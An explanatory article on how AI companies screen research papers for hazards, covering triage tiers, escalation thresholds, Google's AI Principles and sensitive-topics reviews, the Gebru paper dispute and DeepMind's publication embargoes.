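# Tiered triage and escalation thresholds for flagged AI research papers

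## How a research paper is screened for hazard

Hazard screening is the examination of a research paper, before release, for information that could help somebody cause harm. Biologists and computer security researchers developed screening procedures before artificial intelligence (AI) researchers did, and AI companies do most of their screening in private. No organisation can study every paper closely, so each has to sort them, which is called triage. Most papers are released on the authors' own judgement, some go to a specialist, and a few go to an executive. Passing a paper to people with more expertise or authority is called escalation.

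The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "information hazard" for a risk that arises from the spread of true information. Such risks are common in dual-use research, which can serve legitimate purposes or cause harm. For example, a program that finds software flaws helps both engineers who want to fix them and thieves who want to exploit them.

AI researchers have long published nearly everything. *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Toby Shevlane's Oxford dissertation, draws on 42 interviews with people in the field to describe the usual pattern. Researchers train a model with some change of method, compare it with similar models, write up the result in about eight pages, and upload the code and often the model so that others can check the claim. Conference reviewers judge scientific merit. Once the work is published, nobody owns the ideas, and an author who dislikes how others use them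 can insist only on a citation. Strangers can also adapt and use the uploaded code and models.

A lab can release a withheld paper later but cannot take back a published one, which Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues (2023) give as a reason for caution in *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of companies, universities and civil-society groups, lists benefits of caution to the lab itself: fewer legal and public-relations problems, reassurance for employees, and evidence of diligence to show regulators. But openness is also valuable, because outside readers catch mistakes and safety researchers elsewhere can work only on what they can see.

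### The route from the authors to an executive

Reviews range from a simple checklist to approval in several stages by several groups. A multi-stage review usually has three steps: the authors assess their own paper, specialists examine the papers that look risky, and someone senior signs off. Wasil and colleagues wrote the fullest public description of this kind of review. They describe a proposal, not any lab's actual policy, though they note that many industry labs already have some approval process.

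Under one scheme, the authors first fill out a questionnaire on possible misuse, effects on catastrophic risk, effects on the race between labs, and alternatives to full disclosure. Starting with the authors makes sense because they know the work best, but few have any training in risk assessment, and they want to publish. In its white paper *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021), the Partnership on AI warned against judging a paper solely by the risks its authors describe, because that would give authors a reason to hide the serious ones.

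Unchecked self-assessment may not lead researchers to mitigate the hazards they recognise. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025) covers 54 papers on AI agents that carry out cyberattacks. Of these, 31 (57%) acknowledge that others could misuse the work. Among those 31, 48% report no countermeasure and 77% report no concrete one. Researchers might give better answers on a lab's internal form than in a published paper. But these papers are about attack tools, whose potential for misuse is especially hard to overlook.

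Specialists review the paper next. Wasil and colleagues propose a board with at least one member each from a lab's technical safety, governance and security teams. Board members read the abstract, skim the relevant parts, and exempt the paper if it plainly needs no review. Otherwise they read it in full, consider the consequences of release, and recommend in writing that the lab publish it, not publish it, or publish it with changes, such as cutting details of how the lab trained a model.

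The proposal assumes that a board would choose only 3 to 10 decisions for full review at the publication rates of the time. OpenAI's research index listed 18 publications for 2022. Labs have grown a great deal since then, so the estimate is probably out of date. The scheme also relies on hazards being visible in the abstract, but a dangerous detail can just as easily be in an appendix.

Sign-off is the decision to release, change, delay or withhold a paper. In this scheme the lab's leadership decides, and each lab chooses whether the board's view is binding. Leaders can delay a paper until defences are in place, release the work in stages, or publish the paper while giving its hazardous details only to vetted applicants (managed access).

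The reviewers work for the people they advise, which is the weak point of this process. Wasil and colleagues worry that reviewers may fear retaliation for recommending against a paper they know leaders favor. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) proposes one possible remedy. Committee members would sign their names to a public log entry, and if somebody contested a restriction, the case would go to a second committee with at least half its members new to it.

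### Hazard review and the other checks

Before releasing a paper, a company also checks whether it would reveal a trade secret, whether the lawyers should file a patent first, and whether the science is sound. These checks often share one approval system with hazard review, but hazard review protects people outside the company, whereas a trade secret check protects the company itself.

When hazard checks and commercial checks share a system, outsiders have trouble telling why a paper is late. *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) reports that the Financial Times described multiple approvals and a six-month embargo at Google's AI lab as a way to keep a competitive edge. The Partnership on AI foresaw that a company could abuse the process to protect its intellectual property "under the guise of social responsibility". It also named pressures to publish,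 such as career rewards and the advantage of being first.

The same sentence in a document sometimes raises both commercial and hazard concerns. *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews, a fight over what gets made public*, an October 2026 Reuters article, reported on negotiations between AI companies and the outside experts who test their models. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that what labs treat as crucial intellectual property can overlap with information needed to judge a model's risk. That case concerns the testers' reports, but a lab's own papers can contain the same sort of detail, so reviewers cannot always separate commercial passages from hazardous ones. They can still record which concern led them to cut a passage.

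### Flags, triggers and thresholds

A flag marks a paper that may need more than routine review, but does not block it. The trigger is the feature that raises the flag, such as a topic, a result or the model used. A tier is a level of review with its own reviewers and powers, and the threshold is how strong a trigger must be to move the paper to the next tier.

The default determines whether a paper is published or held if no reviewer acts. Wasil and colleagues propose a hold-by-default option called "responsive release". Scientists put a time-stamped paper in an encrypted private repository and publish it once another team reports the same finding. If no team does so within a set time, the scientists may publish anyway. The time stamp preserves their claim to have been first. Robert Hooke protected his claim to the law of springs in the seventeenth century by publishing it as an anagram.

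One of the two broad forms of trigger is list-based, and applies when a paper concerns an item on a fixed list. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) proposes such a trigger for NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences. The proposal covers safety claims that rest on evidence too risky to publish but suitable for confidential review. One expert reviewer may be enough to check that evidence, but a panel of five to seven must do so if it contains material on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, cyber offence, deception or systemic-risk thresholds.

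An outcome-based trigger flags research for what it could cause, whatever its topic. In practice, screening mixes topic and outcome criteria. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) covers only deceptive AI but sorts projects by outcome. Work on deceptive mechanisms that could cause significant or lasting harm falls in a high-risk level, where the proposed safeguards include external review before publication.

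Topic lists are quick to apply, and two people using the same list will usually agree. But lists miss hazards nobody thought to include, and they flag plenty of harmless work on listed topics. Outcome-based triggers can catch unexpected hazards, but only if the reviewer can imagine them, and reasonable reviewers will differ. The Partnership on AI's suggested factors for a higher risk level include both kinds. Research involving protected characteristics is close to a topic, while making some activity "vastly more scalable" is an outcome. Identifying a "significant advance in a contentious domain" takes both a list of contentious domains and a judgement about the advance.

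### An invented paper

Suppose researchers at an AI company write a paper reporting that a frontier model, one of the most capable general AI models at the time, finds software flaws much faster than earlier models did.

A reviewer would notice three signals. First, the paper is relevant to cyberattacks, a topic on almost any list of hazards. Second, it claims a new capability, finding flaws faster. An outcome-based trigger should catch this, since an attacker who finds flaws sooner has more time to exploit them before anyone repairs them. Third, the result comes from a frontier model. Readers may be able to repeat the result if the model is already public, and even if it isn't, rival developers learn what is now possible.

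The claim that makes a paper worth publishing is also the one that should worry the reviewer, so researchers who write "much faster" in the abstract have a motive to write "incremental" on the hazard form. The Partnership on AI's rule of thumb is that a larger contribution calls for more reflection on its effects, but it conceded that this rule might tempt researchers to play their contribution down.

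These signals justify flagging a paper, but whether it crosses an escalation threshold depends on how much it adds to what an attacker can already do. A table of success rates adds little compared with working attack code or a list of unrepaired flaws.

In March 2019, weeks after OpenAI withheld the full trained version of its language model GPT-2, the Partnership on AI and OpenAI hosted a dinner where guests rehearsed a case much like this one. They played the review panel of an imaginary technology company and considered several invented breakthroughs, including automated detection of software vulnerabilities. According to Leibowicz, Adler and Eckersley, in *When Is It Appropriate to Publish High-Stakes AI Research?*, the discussion suggested that refusing to publish might only delay similar work elsewhere by a few months or years, and that it made more sense to ask what defenders could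 do in that time.

In an unscientific survey of 20 researchers, one group thought openness was the best norm in almost all cases, another thought review before publication could be useful, and a third preferred sharing within trusted groups. They agreed on little except that any restrictions should be standard across the field.

### What the Partnership on AI asked for in 2021

Two years later the Partnership on AI published its white paper, with six recommendations for three groups.

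It asked authors to state what their paper contributes and why they did the work, to discuss its likely consequences as a normal part of research, and to report the computing power used, which shows how many others could repeat the work. To avoid boilerplate, it asked them to focus on the capability their own paper adds and to cite earlier work for the rest.

The Partnership on AI mainly asked research leaders to review work earlier, including when a team first forms an idea. A team can still change a project at an early stage, but once the paper is finished, reviewers can only redact, delay or refuse it. The Partnership also asked leaders to commend researchers who point out dangers. Researchers may stay quiet for fear that a rival will publish first while their own paper is in review.

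For conferences and journals, the Partnership separated two jobs. Ordinary peer reviewers would judge how seriously the authors had considered the consequences of their work, much as they judge the discussion of earlier literature. A different group, with experts from several disciplines, would decide what to do about papers that pose a significant risk.

The white paper was voluntary and offered as a basis for discussion. It acknowledged that review could move too slowly for the field, become box-ticking, or create a false sense of security, and that a published discussion of misuse might guide attackers. The most important gap for triage is that the field had no consensus on what counts as risky research, and the paper did not settle the question. It suggested risk levels like the biosafety levels of biological laboratories, but offered only an incomplete list of factors.

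### Five questions, and what the public record holds

Any review system, in AI or elsewhere, has to settle five questions. The scheme of Wasil and colleagues provides example answers, but despite its careful design, it settles one question only partly.

| Question | Answer in the proposal by Wasil and colleagues |
|---|---|
| What raises the flag? | A possible dual-use concern in a paper, model or other release |
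| Who assesses first? | The authors by questionnaire, then board members from the abstract |
| Who decides? | The lab's leadership, unless the lab makes the board's view binding |
| What happens if nobody acts? | The board has no stated default; under responsive release the paper stays private |
| How long does it take? | A fixed period, with two weeks as an example |

As of October 2026, no complete set of written rules for escalating papers has surfaced from any company that builds frontier AI models. This is more certain for OpenAI and Google DeepMind than for Anthropic, Microsoft or Meta, and a company may well have such rules internally.

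The labs do write rules of this kind for models. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, compares the published safety policies of 12 companies. All 12 have provisions on accountability, and most describe capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards.

A few company statements describe how papers are reviewed. Google has outlined its review process at a high level, and DeepMind (2022) said that an interdisciplinary Institutional Review Committee met every two weeks to evaluate projects, papers and collaborations. DeepMind's description covers who reviews the work and how often, but includes no threshold.

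Most of the remaining evidence comes from press reports and staff. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI in a Bad Light* reports that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, complained that the company's outputs were "reviewed from so many different angles" that he found it hard to publish on all the topics he cared about. In *On closed door safety research*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, another former OpenAI policy researcher describes an approval process that required more and more steps, while a lead researcher at Anthropic says colleagues are "generally very free to publish things". These are a handful of mostly anonymous recollections, and the post includes a warning that its accounts are neither thorough nor balanced.

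## Google's three-tier AI Principles review

Google has described its internal review in more detail than any other large AI company. In June 2018 it adopted its AI Principles, which set seven objectives, such as avoiding unfair bias and testing for safety, and named four kinds of application Google would not build, including weapons. Where a technology carried a material risk of harm, Google promised to proceed only if the benefits "substantially outweigh the risks". It then set up a review to apply the principles to individual projects.

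The review covered products, customer deals and research papers, and it looked at fairness, privacy and misuse. Nearly everything outsiders know about it comes from Google's statements, mostly yearly progress reports in which the company chose the examples. Google has not published the internal rules. Google also has a review process for research papers, which it updated in 2021 after a prominent researcher left.

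### From three groups to three tiers

In December 2018 Google described three review groups. A responsible innovation team, which included ethicists, social scientists, human rights specialists and lawyers, did the initial assessments. Senior experts from across Alphabet, Google's parent company, advised on the technology and its uses. A council of senior executives handled the most difficult cases. The senior experts could make launch decisions themselves, according to Google's *AI Principles 1-Year Progress Update* (2019), so a contested case did not always have to reach the council.

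By the time of Google's *2021 AI Principles Progress Update*, the first tier was the product teams, which had their own specialists in privacy, user experience, and trust and safety. The second tier now included the responsible innovation team, which had started with about six full-time employees, and committees for particular parts of the business. One of these committees, the Health Ethics Committee, covered both health research and health products. The third tier was the Advanced Technology Review Council (ATRC), a rotating group of senior executives from the product, research and business sides of Google. Google credits the ATRC with a decision the executive council made in 2018, so the two seem to be the same body.

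The new arrangement moved the first assessment closer to the people building the product, who have the same conflict of interest as authors assessing their own papers. Google did not explain who did the first-tier review when a paper was not tied to a product.

Google published a voting rule for one second-tier committee, made up of four senior executives in its cloud computing business. The committee reviewed early-stage customer deals for custom AI, and all four members had to agree on any decision. One dissenter could therefore prevent the committee from accepting or refusing a deal, and the committee could escalate the case.

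### How a paper went through the review

Google divided the review process into intake, analysis, adjustment and decision. Its *AI Principles 2020 Progress update* (2020) describes the review of a paper on deepfakes, which are realistic fake images or videos of real people. Google has described the reviews of few other papers.

Early in 2020, a Google researcher and collaborators at the University of California, Berkeley, identified five types of attack that could fool a leading deepfake detector. The researcher asked for a review of how to use and publish the findings, as any employee could. Reviewers also looked through upcoming projects, including research papers, for any with heightened risk, without waiting for a request.

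At the analysis stage, reviewers considered the scale of the possible benefits and harms, consulted internal experts, and looked for similar cases. The deepfake paper could help forgers evade detection, but it could also help developers fix weaknesses in their detectors.

During adjustment, reviewers could recommend technical tests or changes and bring in outside advisers. The project team then revised its plans. In this case, Google decided not to release the model the researchers had used, so that nobody could use it to evade detectors.

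The review team approved the paper, and the researchers presented it at a workshop on media forensics. Google does not mention the executives in its account, so the case apparently ended in the second tier.

Publishing the paper but withholding the model makes an attack harder, but a skilled forger might still rebuild the model from the paper. Google did not estimate how much protection this provided.

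### Earlier decisions as precedents

According to Google's *The AI Principles Review Process*, an undated one-page summary, reviewers used past decisions much as judges use case law. The central team kept a library of cases, looked for patterns in them, and revisited them as new solutions appeared.

Google's text-to-speech research shows how a decision on one paper could lead to a company-wide policy. A research group wrote a paper on a system that could learn a new voice with much less time and data. The system could help people who had lost their voices, but criminals could also use it to impersonate somebody or get past a voice-activated lock. The reviewers considered whether publishing the paper might cause overall harm, and judged the potential for misuse limited because the system needed better recordings than an attacker could collect from the internet and listeners could still tell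 the generated voices from real ones. Google cleared the paper but did not plan to release the models or the code for making them.

Several reviews of text-to-speech projects then went up to the executive council, which set a company-wide approach that included not open-sourcing text-to-speech models. Google's *Putting our AI Principles into practice* (2020), a set of slides for a Japanese ministry, summarises the outcomes: the research was "publishable with cautionary language", and the technology was acceptable only with the user's consent.

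Google's cloud business made a similar series of decisions on credit scoring, which Google had regarded as an area of concern for unfair algorithms since 2017. In 2019 a committee decided against a creditworthiness product because it could disadvantage people by gender or race, and it reaffirmed the decision in mid-2020. Another committee turned down many of the custom projects customers proposed. These decisions led Google to pause all custom work on creditworthiness until it could reduce the risks.

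Precedents save time and help reviewers treat similar cases alike. By 2021 Google was also testing written guidelines, based partly on precedent, for surveillance, synthetic media and technology that responds to emotions. It wanted to make reviews more consistent and to review more cases.

But precedents can become outdated. The reviewers cleared the text-to-speech paper partly because listeners in 2019 could tell synthetic voices from real ones, and that reason no longer applies once the synthetic voices improve. Outsiders cannot check whether Google has updated such decisions, because the case library is private.

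### What sent a case to the executives

Google described the escalation threshold slightly differently each year. In 2018 the council took the "most complex and difficult issues", including decisions affecting several products. In 2021 the ATRC handled escalations, the most complex cases and those that would set a precedent. Google's *2022 AI Principles Progress Update* (2022) adds that a case could set a precedent because the technology was so new, and that the council also ruled on urgent escalations.

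None of these criteria directly measures how much harm a project could do. A quite dangerous paper might stay with the central team because it affects no Google product and resembles an earlier case, while a fairly harmless technology could reach the executives because a dozen products were going to use it. The criteria make sense for a company deciding which questions need a common policy, but they work less well for hazard screening, where most of the people at risk are outside the company.

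In 2022, Google's central team adopted an updated framework that graded risk by a harm's size, likelihood and frequency. Reviewers also counted the harm of not launching something useful. However, Google did not publish a level of risk at which a case had to go to the executives.

### The number of reviews and three outcomes

Google conducted more than 100 reviews in the first six months, or about four a week. Most projects complied with the principles. Google later reported reviewing hundreds of projects a year, without separating papers from products and deals. It said in 2021 that it had published more than 3,300 research papers since 2018, or over 800 a year, so most papers probably went out without a formal AI Principles review.

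One early case was research on visual speech recognition, or lip-reading by computer. The technology could help people who cannot hear or speak, but it could also let someone eavesdrop on a conversation from a silent video. Google said it had modified the research to clearly describe the assistive benefits and the model limitations that reduced the potential for misuse. It did not say whether the researchers removed any technical details.

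In its best-known early decision, in 2018, the executive council considered a proposal from Google's cloud reviewers not to offer a general-purpose facial recognition interface, which would have let customers build the technology into their own software. The council agreed to hold it back until Google had worked through the technology and policy questions, and advised the team to focus on narrow uses.

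Google later built a tool that recognises only celebrities, for media companies to search their archives. It commissioned a human rights assessment from the non-profit Business for Social Responsibility, which warned that customers could use the tool for surveillance. Google limited access to vetted customers, barred them from adding faces to its celebrity list, and let celebrities opt out. The ATRC approved the release. These restrictions resemble managed access to a paper, except that a company can later cut off a customer who misuses a tool.

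In 2021 the ATRC ruled that research on large language models could continue cautiously, but that Google should not launch one without a full AI Principles review. This was a list-based trigger because it applied to every large language model, regardless of apparent risk. Google did not say whether "cautiously" meant any extra check on papers about the models.

The ruling affected how Google handled LaMDA, its language model for conversation, the next year. LaMDA went through eleven AI Principles reviews, and the ATRC reviewed it twice. The council put testing and safeguards ahead of getting the technology to market quickly.

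### What remains in 2026

In 2018, Google promised an external advisory group. The group had eight members, and Google shut it down about a week after creating it, amid a controversy over one member's social views, according to ITPro's *Google scraps embattled AI ethics board after a week*. Google did not report a replacement in its later updates, so its own employees continued to decide cases.

In 2022 Google moved the responsible innovation team into its Office of Compliance and Integrity, and called the move a sign of maturity. OODA Loop's *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog*, citing Wired, reports that in January 2024 the team lost its leader and Google began to restructure it. The team had conducted over 500 reviews the year before, including one of the chatbot Bard. Digital Watch's *Google restructures its responsible AI innovation team* reports that 90% of the staff moved to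 the trust and safety team. A Google spokesperson said the work would continue in a stronger form but gave no details.

Google's *Progress Report* (February 2026) describes a system organised around launches. A Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind approves the release of models. Applications go through expert risk reviews and several launch forums of their own. An AGI (artificial general intelligence) Futures Council, drawn from Google's senior management and Alphabet's board, makes recommendations on long-term risks and opportunities. Google does not describe it as ruling on individual cases the way the ATRC did.

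| Question | AI Principles review, 2018–2022 | Governance forums, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What raises the flag? | An employee's request, or a reviewer's check of upcoming work | The planned launch of a model or application |
| Who assesses first? | The responsible innovation team; by 2021, specialists in product teams | Expert reviewers |
| Who decides? | The central team, or executives for complex, new or far-reaching cases | Google DeepMind's forum for models, other forums for applications |
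| What happens if nobody acts? | No general default published; from 2021, language models could not launch without full review | No general default published; models need approval before release |
| How long does it take? | No time limit published | No time limit published |

Google said in 2020 that its review teams met regularly, but it did not say how often they met, how long a paper might wait, or what happened to a paper if the reviewers were late. A paper that nobody flagged presumably went through the ordinary research approvals.

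The 2026 report contains no procedure for reviewing papers. It lists some of Google's published research, including a March 2025 framework for evaluating how well AI systems can carry out cyberattacks, but does not state who cleared that work for release. It also does not mention the ATRC or the responsible innovation team, so it is unclear from the report whether the ATRC still meets or other forums have absorbed its work.

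## Google's paper approval rules for sensitive and strategic research

The AI Principles review examined only a small share of Google's research. Every paper also has to pass an ordinary approval system before its authors can submit it to a conference or journal, and Google has added conditions for some papers. In 2020 it introduced a "sensitive topics" review for papers on a list of subjects. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind was holding back papers it considered strategic.

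Google has published neither rule. Most of what outsiders know comes from internal webpages and emails that reporters obtained, and from current and former employees, many of them anonymous.

### Ordinary approval

In 2020 Google researchers submitted their papers through a system called PubApprove. Eight current and former employees told Reuters that the standard review looked for problems such as disclosing trade secrets. In one case, according to an employees' letter that VentureBeat reported, a subject expert and the author's manager approved the paper.

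Jeff Dean, who headed Google's research division, told staff in an email that Google required two weeks to review a paper and that papers often needed changes. Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* includes the full email. Dean also said that Google aimed to rival peer-reviewed journals in rigour, according to MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google*. But Nicolas Le Roux, a Google researcher in Montreal, said reviewers had always checked his submissions for sensitive material and never for the quality of the literature review.

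A reviewer can probably check a paper for trade secrets in an afternoon, but may need the full two weeks to judge whether it covers the relevant literature. Google's staff and managers seem to have had different ideas of what the review was for, which would help explain why they also disagreed about how seriously to take the time limit.

### The list of sensitive topics

The sensitive topics review added another round of scrutiny. Reuters reporters Dave and Dastin revealed it in December 2020, and three current employees told them it had begun that June. Google asked researchers to consult its legal, policy and public relations teams before pursuing topics such as face analysis, sentiment analysis (software that infers people's feelings or opinions), and sorting people by race, gender or political affiliation.

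The list had dozens of entries, including countries (China, Iran and Israel) and industries such as oil, insurance, telecoms and self-driving cars. It also covered religion, COVID-19, location data, home security, bias in Google's own services, and software that personalises or recommends web content. According to an internal webpage, "seemingly inoffensive projects" could raise "ethical, reputational, regulatory or legal issues".

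Some of these topics carry risks for people outside Google. Research on faces or location data, for example, can help somebody track people who don't want to be tracked. Others, such as the oil industry, look more like subjects Google wanted to avoid quarreling about in public. The reasons given on the webpage are mostly about trouble for the company.

A broad list of topics triggered the extra review. Dean said that Google's researchers had published more than 200 papers on responsible AI in the previous year, among more than 1,000 projects in total. Work on recommendation systems or on bias in Google's products was automatically on the list, so researchers whose job was to find fault with AI would have faced the extra review more often than most of their colleagues.

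*Google pledges changes to research oversight after internal revolt* (Dastin and Dave, 2021) describes a recording of a staff meeting at which Dean said the review "is and was confusing". He had asked a senior research director, Zoubin Ghahramani, to clarify the rules. Maggie Johnson, the research unit's chief operating officer, said teams were already testing a questionnaire to assess projects for risk and help scientists navigate the reviews. Google planned to introduce it by the end of June 2021, and Johnson expected most papers to need no extra vetting.

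Unlike a topic list, a questionnaire can let a harmless paper about insurance through quickly. But it depends on authors answering candidly, and Google has not published the questions or the answers that would send a paper to the next tier.

### Edits to three papers

Reuters found at least three papers that Google's reviewers had asked authors to soften. The sensitive topics review may not have prompted all three requests, since managers could also step in during ordinary approval.

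One paper was about recommendation systems, which choose what people see on services such as YouTube. A senior manager who read it shortly before publication told the authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone", but added that they need not hide from the real challenges. The draft had expressed concern that such systems could promote disinformation, unfair results and political polarisation. The published version says the systems can promote accurate information, fairness and diversity of content. The authors removed every reference to Google products, and the paper does not credit the Google researchers who worked on it, for reasons Reuters could not find out.

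Another paper was about AI that interprets a foreign language. According to a source, its authors toned down a reference to mistakes by Google Translate at reviewers' request. The published paper mentions that they used Google Translate and, in a separate sentence, that they reviewed and fixed inaccurate translations.

*Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, the paper with the longest review, showed that language models can reproduce personal data and copyrighted text from their training data, including a page of a Harry Potter novel. A Google employee described the review as a "long-haul" involving more than 100 emails between researchers and reviewers. A draft discussed how such leaks could infringe copyright or violate European privacy law, but the authors removed that discussion before Google published the paper.

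In February 2021 one of the authors, Nicholas Carlini, emailed hundreds of colleagues about the changes that company lawyers had required. According to Dastin and Dave, who saw the email, the authors had to change "concerns" to "considerations" and "dangers" to "risks", and delete the words "breach" and "sensitive". They also had to delete references to Google technology and their finding that AI had leaked copyrighted content.

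Google disputed that its lawyers were trying to control the tone. It said it had no issue with the paper's topics but had found legal terms used inaccurately, and had therefore edited the paper thoroughly. That could explain the deletion of "breach", which has a legal meaning, but it poorly explains the replacement of "concerns" with "considerations". Margaret Mitchell, who co-led Google's ethical AI team, told Reuters that blocking suitable research for reasons unrelated to good peer review would be "a serious problem of censorship".

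Google had asked researchers to consult the three teams before pursuing a sensitive topic, when changing course is easy. But in at least one of these cases, the reviewers intervened when the paper was nearly ready to publish and little except the wording could still be changed.

### The Gebru paper and the two-week rule

The best-known dispute over Google's approval system was about a paper co-written by Timnit Gebru, Mitchell's co-leader, and Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* surveyed the risks of large language models, including the energy needed to train them, the difficulty of checking enormous data sets for bias, the neglect of other lines of research, and how easily fluent text can fool people. It reported no new experiments. At the time, Google was using a large language model in its search engine.

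Gebru told the public relations and policy teams about the paper before she and her co-authors wrote it. By her account, the teams asked for updates over the next two months but gave no feedback. Nearly 30 colleagues also assessed the paper. According to Vice, the paper entered internal review on 7 October 2020 and was approved the next day. VentureBeat puts the approval in September, but the October date fits better with Dean's complaint that reviewers had only a day's notice. *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* (Simonite, 2021) reports that Gebru first contacted Bender about the subject in September, which also fits the October date.

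About six weeks after the approval, Megan Kacholia, a research executive, told Gebru to withdraw the paper or take the Google authors' names off it. Gebru had about a week, until the day after Thanksgiving.

Google and its critics agree that the normal process approved the paper and that Google later withdrew the approval, as the blog post *What is the Right Response to Employer Misbehavior in Research?* points out. They disagree about whether the first approval should have counted.

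Dean objected that the authors had shared the paper a day before its deadline, and that somebody had approved it and the authors had submitted it without waiting for the reviewers' feedback. A team from several departments then read it "as part of our regular process" and found that it ignored too much relevant research. Dean cited newer work on making large models more efficient and on reducing bias as examples.

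The employees who wrote the letter answered that late review was normal. According to Vice, most internal reviews in their data happened right before the deadline, and 41% happened after it. They also complained that Google had given the authors no written feedback and no chance to revise the paper, although the final version wasn't due for more than a month.

If the employees' figures are right, Google was not enforcing the two-week rule, and the Gebru paper was not unusual in being late. This doesn't show that the early approval was sound. Dean could have been right that the system was letting through papers nobody had read closely enough, in which case the problem went well beyond one paper about language models.

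The literature objection seems fixable, since authors normally settle this kind of argument by revising the paper. Dean's complaint about energy efficiency concerned one of the paper's eight sections, according to Simonite. The draft that MIT Technology Review obtained cited 128 works and mentioned some efforts to reduce the size and cost of models and to measure their bias, though it argued that these had not been enough. At the February staff meeting, Dean also said it was a problem to cite environmental data "off by close to a factor of a hundred" while ignoring better figures. Gebru defended the citation.

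Part of the problem was that approval did not depend on the two-week period. An expert and a manager could approve a paper in a day, while a larger group was entitled to two weeks and could apparently object at any point after that. If Google needed the larger group's consent, PubApprove should not have approved the paper without it. If the group was only advising, its late objections needed a stronger justification than a missed deadline.

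Gebru had warned the public relations and policy teams early, as the sensitive topics policy asked of researchers, and they had not objected, but it is also unclear whether their silence entitled her to go ahead. Reuters could not determine whether the paper had gone through the sensitive topics review at all. Google could have removed the ambiguity about silence by treating a paper as cleared if a consulted team had not replied within two weeks, or by holding it until the team replied.

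Google also counted the two weeks back from the conference's submission deadline. The public usually sees a paper months after submission, so Google still had time to negotiate changes. A rule that gave internal reviewers until the final version was due would have been easier to follow. But submitting a hazardous paper is itself a form of release, because conference reviewers read the full text and drafts can leak.

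Gebru had no way to contest the objections to her paper. Her manager, Samy Bengio, received a document listing the paper's supposed flaws, with instructions to read it to her but not send it. By her recollection and notes, the objections were that the paper was too bleak and that Google had engineered its own uses of language models to avoid the pitfalls the paper described. She wrote a six-page reply asking how she might revise the paper, but says it was ignored. Google told Simonite that managers had kept the feedback vague partly because they feared she would spread it inside the company.

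It is unclear even who made the decision. Dean wrote in his email that he and Kacholia made the final decision, while Gebru recalls Kacholia saying that product leaders and others had found the work unacceptable. A member of the executive council that ruled on difficult AI Principles cases had heard about the paper and asked for a copy, but Gebru never had the chance to send one. Kahn (2020) reports in *Backlash against Google grows over firing of prominent Black A.I. researcher* that more than 1,400 people, nearly 600 of them Google employees, soon signed an open letter asking the company to explain publicly what had happened.

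Despite the order, the paper appeared in the conference's 2021 proceedings with Gebru and Bender among the authors, according to Language Log's *Stochastic parrots*. Google's sign-off requirement covers its employees, but the company had no comparable control over Bender, a tenured professor elsewhere. Any company's review of joint work has the same limit unless the outside authors agree to its rules at the start.

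### Delays for strategic papers

Google tightened its rules again after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. The Washington Post reported in 2023 that Google would publish AI papers only after it had a chance to build the findings into its own products. According to Fox Business's *Google, OpenAI to restrict public AI research releases as competition heats up*, one reason was a worry that Google's papers had helped OpenAI develop ChatGPT.

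Dean has described a looser version of this policy himself. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, apparently recorded in December 2024, he said that Google publishes some techniques openly and puts others into products before deciding whether to publish a full paper or a less detailed description. He gave the example of night photography on Google's Pixel phones, where a full research paper followed the product. He also said, "Some things we think are super critical we might not publish."

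In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had stricter rules for publishing research. The report relied on seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Researchers needed several approvals to publish, and DeepMind could embargo a paper, delaying its publication for a set period.

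Summaries of the report differ on how the embargo worked. Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* describes a six-month wait for content that the company deemed strategic. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* says that papers sometimes waited up to six months, and that DeepMind blocked others entirely if they contained sensitive information about its Gemini models or comparisons that made Gemini look bad.

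Former DeepMind scientists also said the company was reluctant to release studies that could help competitors or show where Gemini was weaker than rival models. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* adds that DeepMind also held back work exposing weaknesses in OpenAI's models. One current researcher could not imagine the company now releasing the 2017 Google paper that introduced the Transformer, the design behind today's large language models.

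DeepMind defended the changes, saying that it remained committed to advancing AI research while balancing strategic and competitive interests, according to a paraphrase in *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge*. The reply does not dispute that commercial interests affect what DeepMind publishes.

Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs the Norwegian AI company Iris.ai, told The Next Web that under such rules she found it hard to imagine DeepMind so readily releasing a project as important as AlphaFold, its system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Her company benefits from open research, so she is not a neutral observer. In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that Google was overhauling DeepMind's research strategy and had reassigned most of AlphaFold's original authors within the past year, according to PYMNTS's *Google Reshuffles Nobel-Winning DeepMind AI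 Team*. Staffing affects the kind of papers DeepMind writes but is only indirect evidence of how it approves them. DeepMind may have changed the embargo since 2025.

| Question | Ordinary approval, 2020 | Sensitive topics review, 2020 | DeepMind's strategic papers, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What raises the flag? | Any paper leaving the company | A topic on the list | Commercial value, or an unflattering comparison |
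| Who assesses first? | A subject expert and the author's manager, in the Gebru case | Legal, policy and public relations teams | Not reported |
| Who decides? | The manager, though research executives could reverse the decision | Not reported | Several approvers, whom the reports do not name |
| What happens if nobody acts? | No default reported | No default reported | The paper presumably stays unpublished |
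| How long does it take? | Two weeks on paper, sometimes a day in practice | No limit reported; one paper took more than 100 emails | Up to six months, or indefinitely |

### How the two triggers would handle a hazardous paper

Suppose the invented paper on a model that finds software flaws came from Google. None of the topics Reuters named is about cyberattacks, but Reuters published only part of the list. If the paper were flagged, it would go to legal, policy and public relations staff. They could judge whether the paper might embarrass Google or get the company sued, but they would need a security specialist to estimate how much it would help an attacker.

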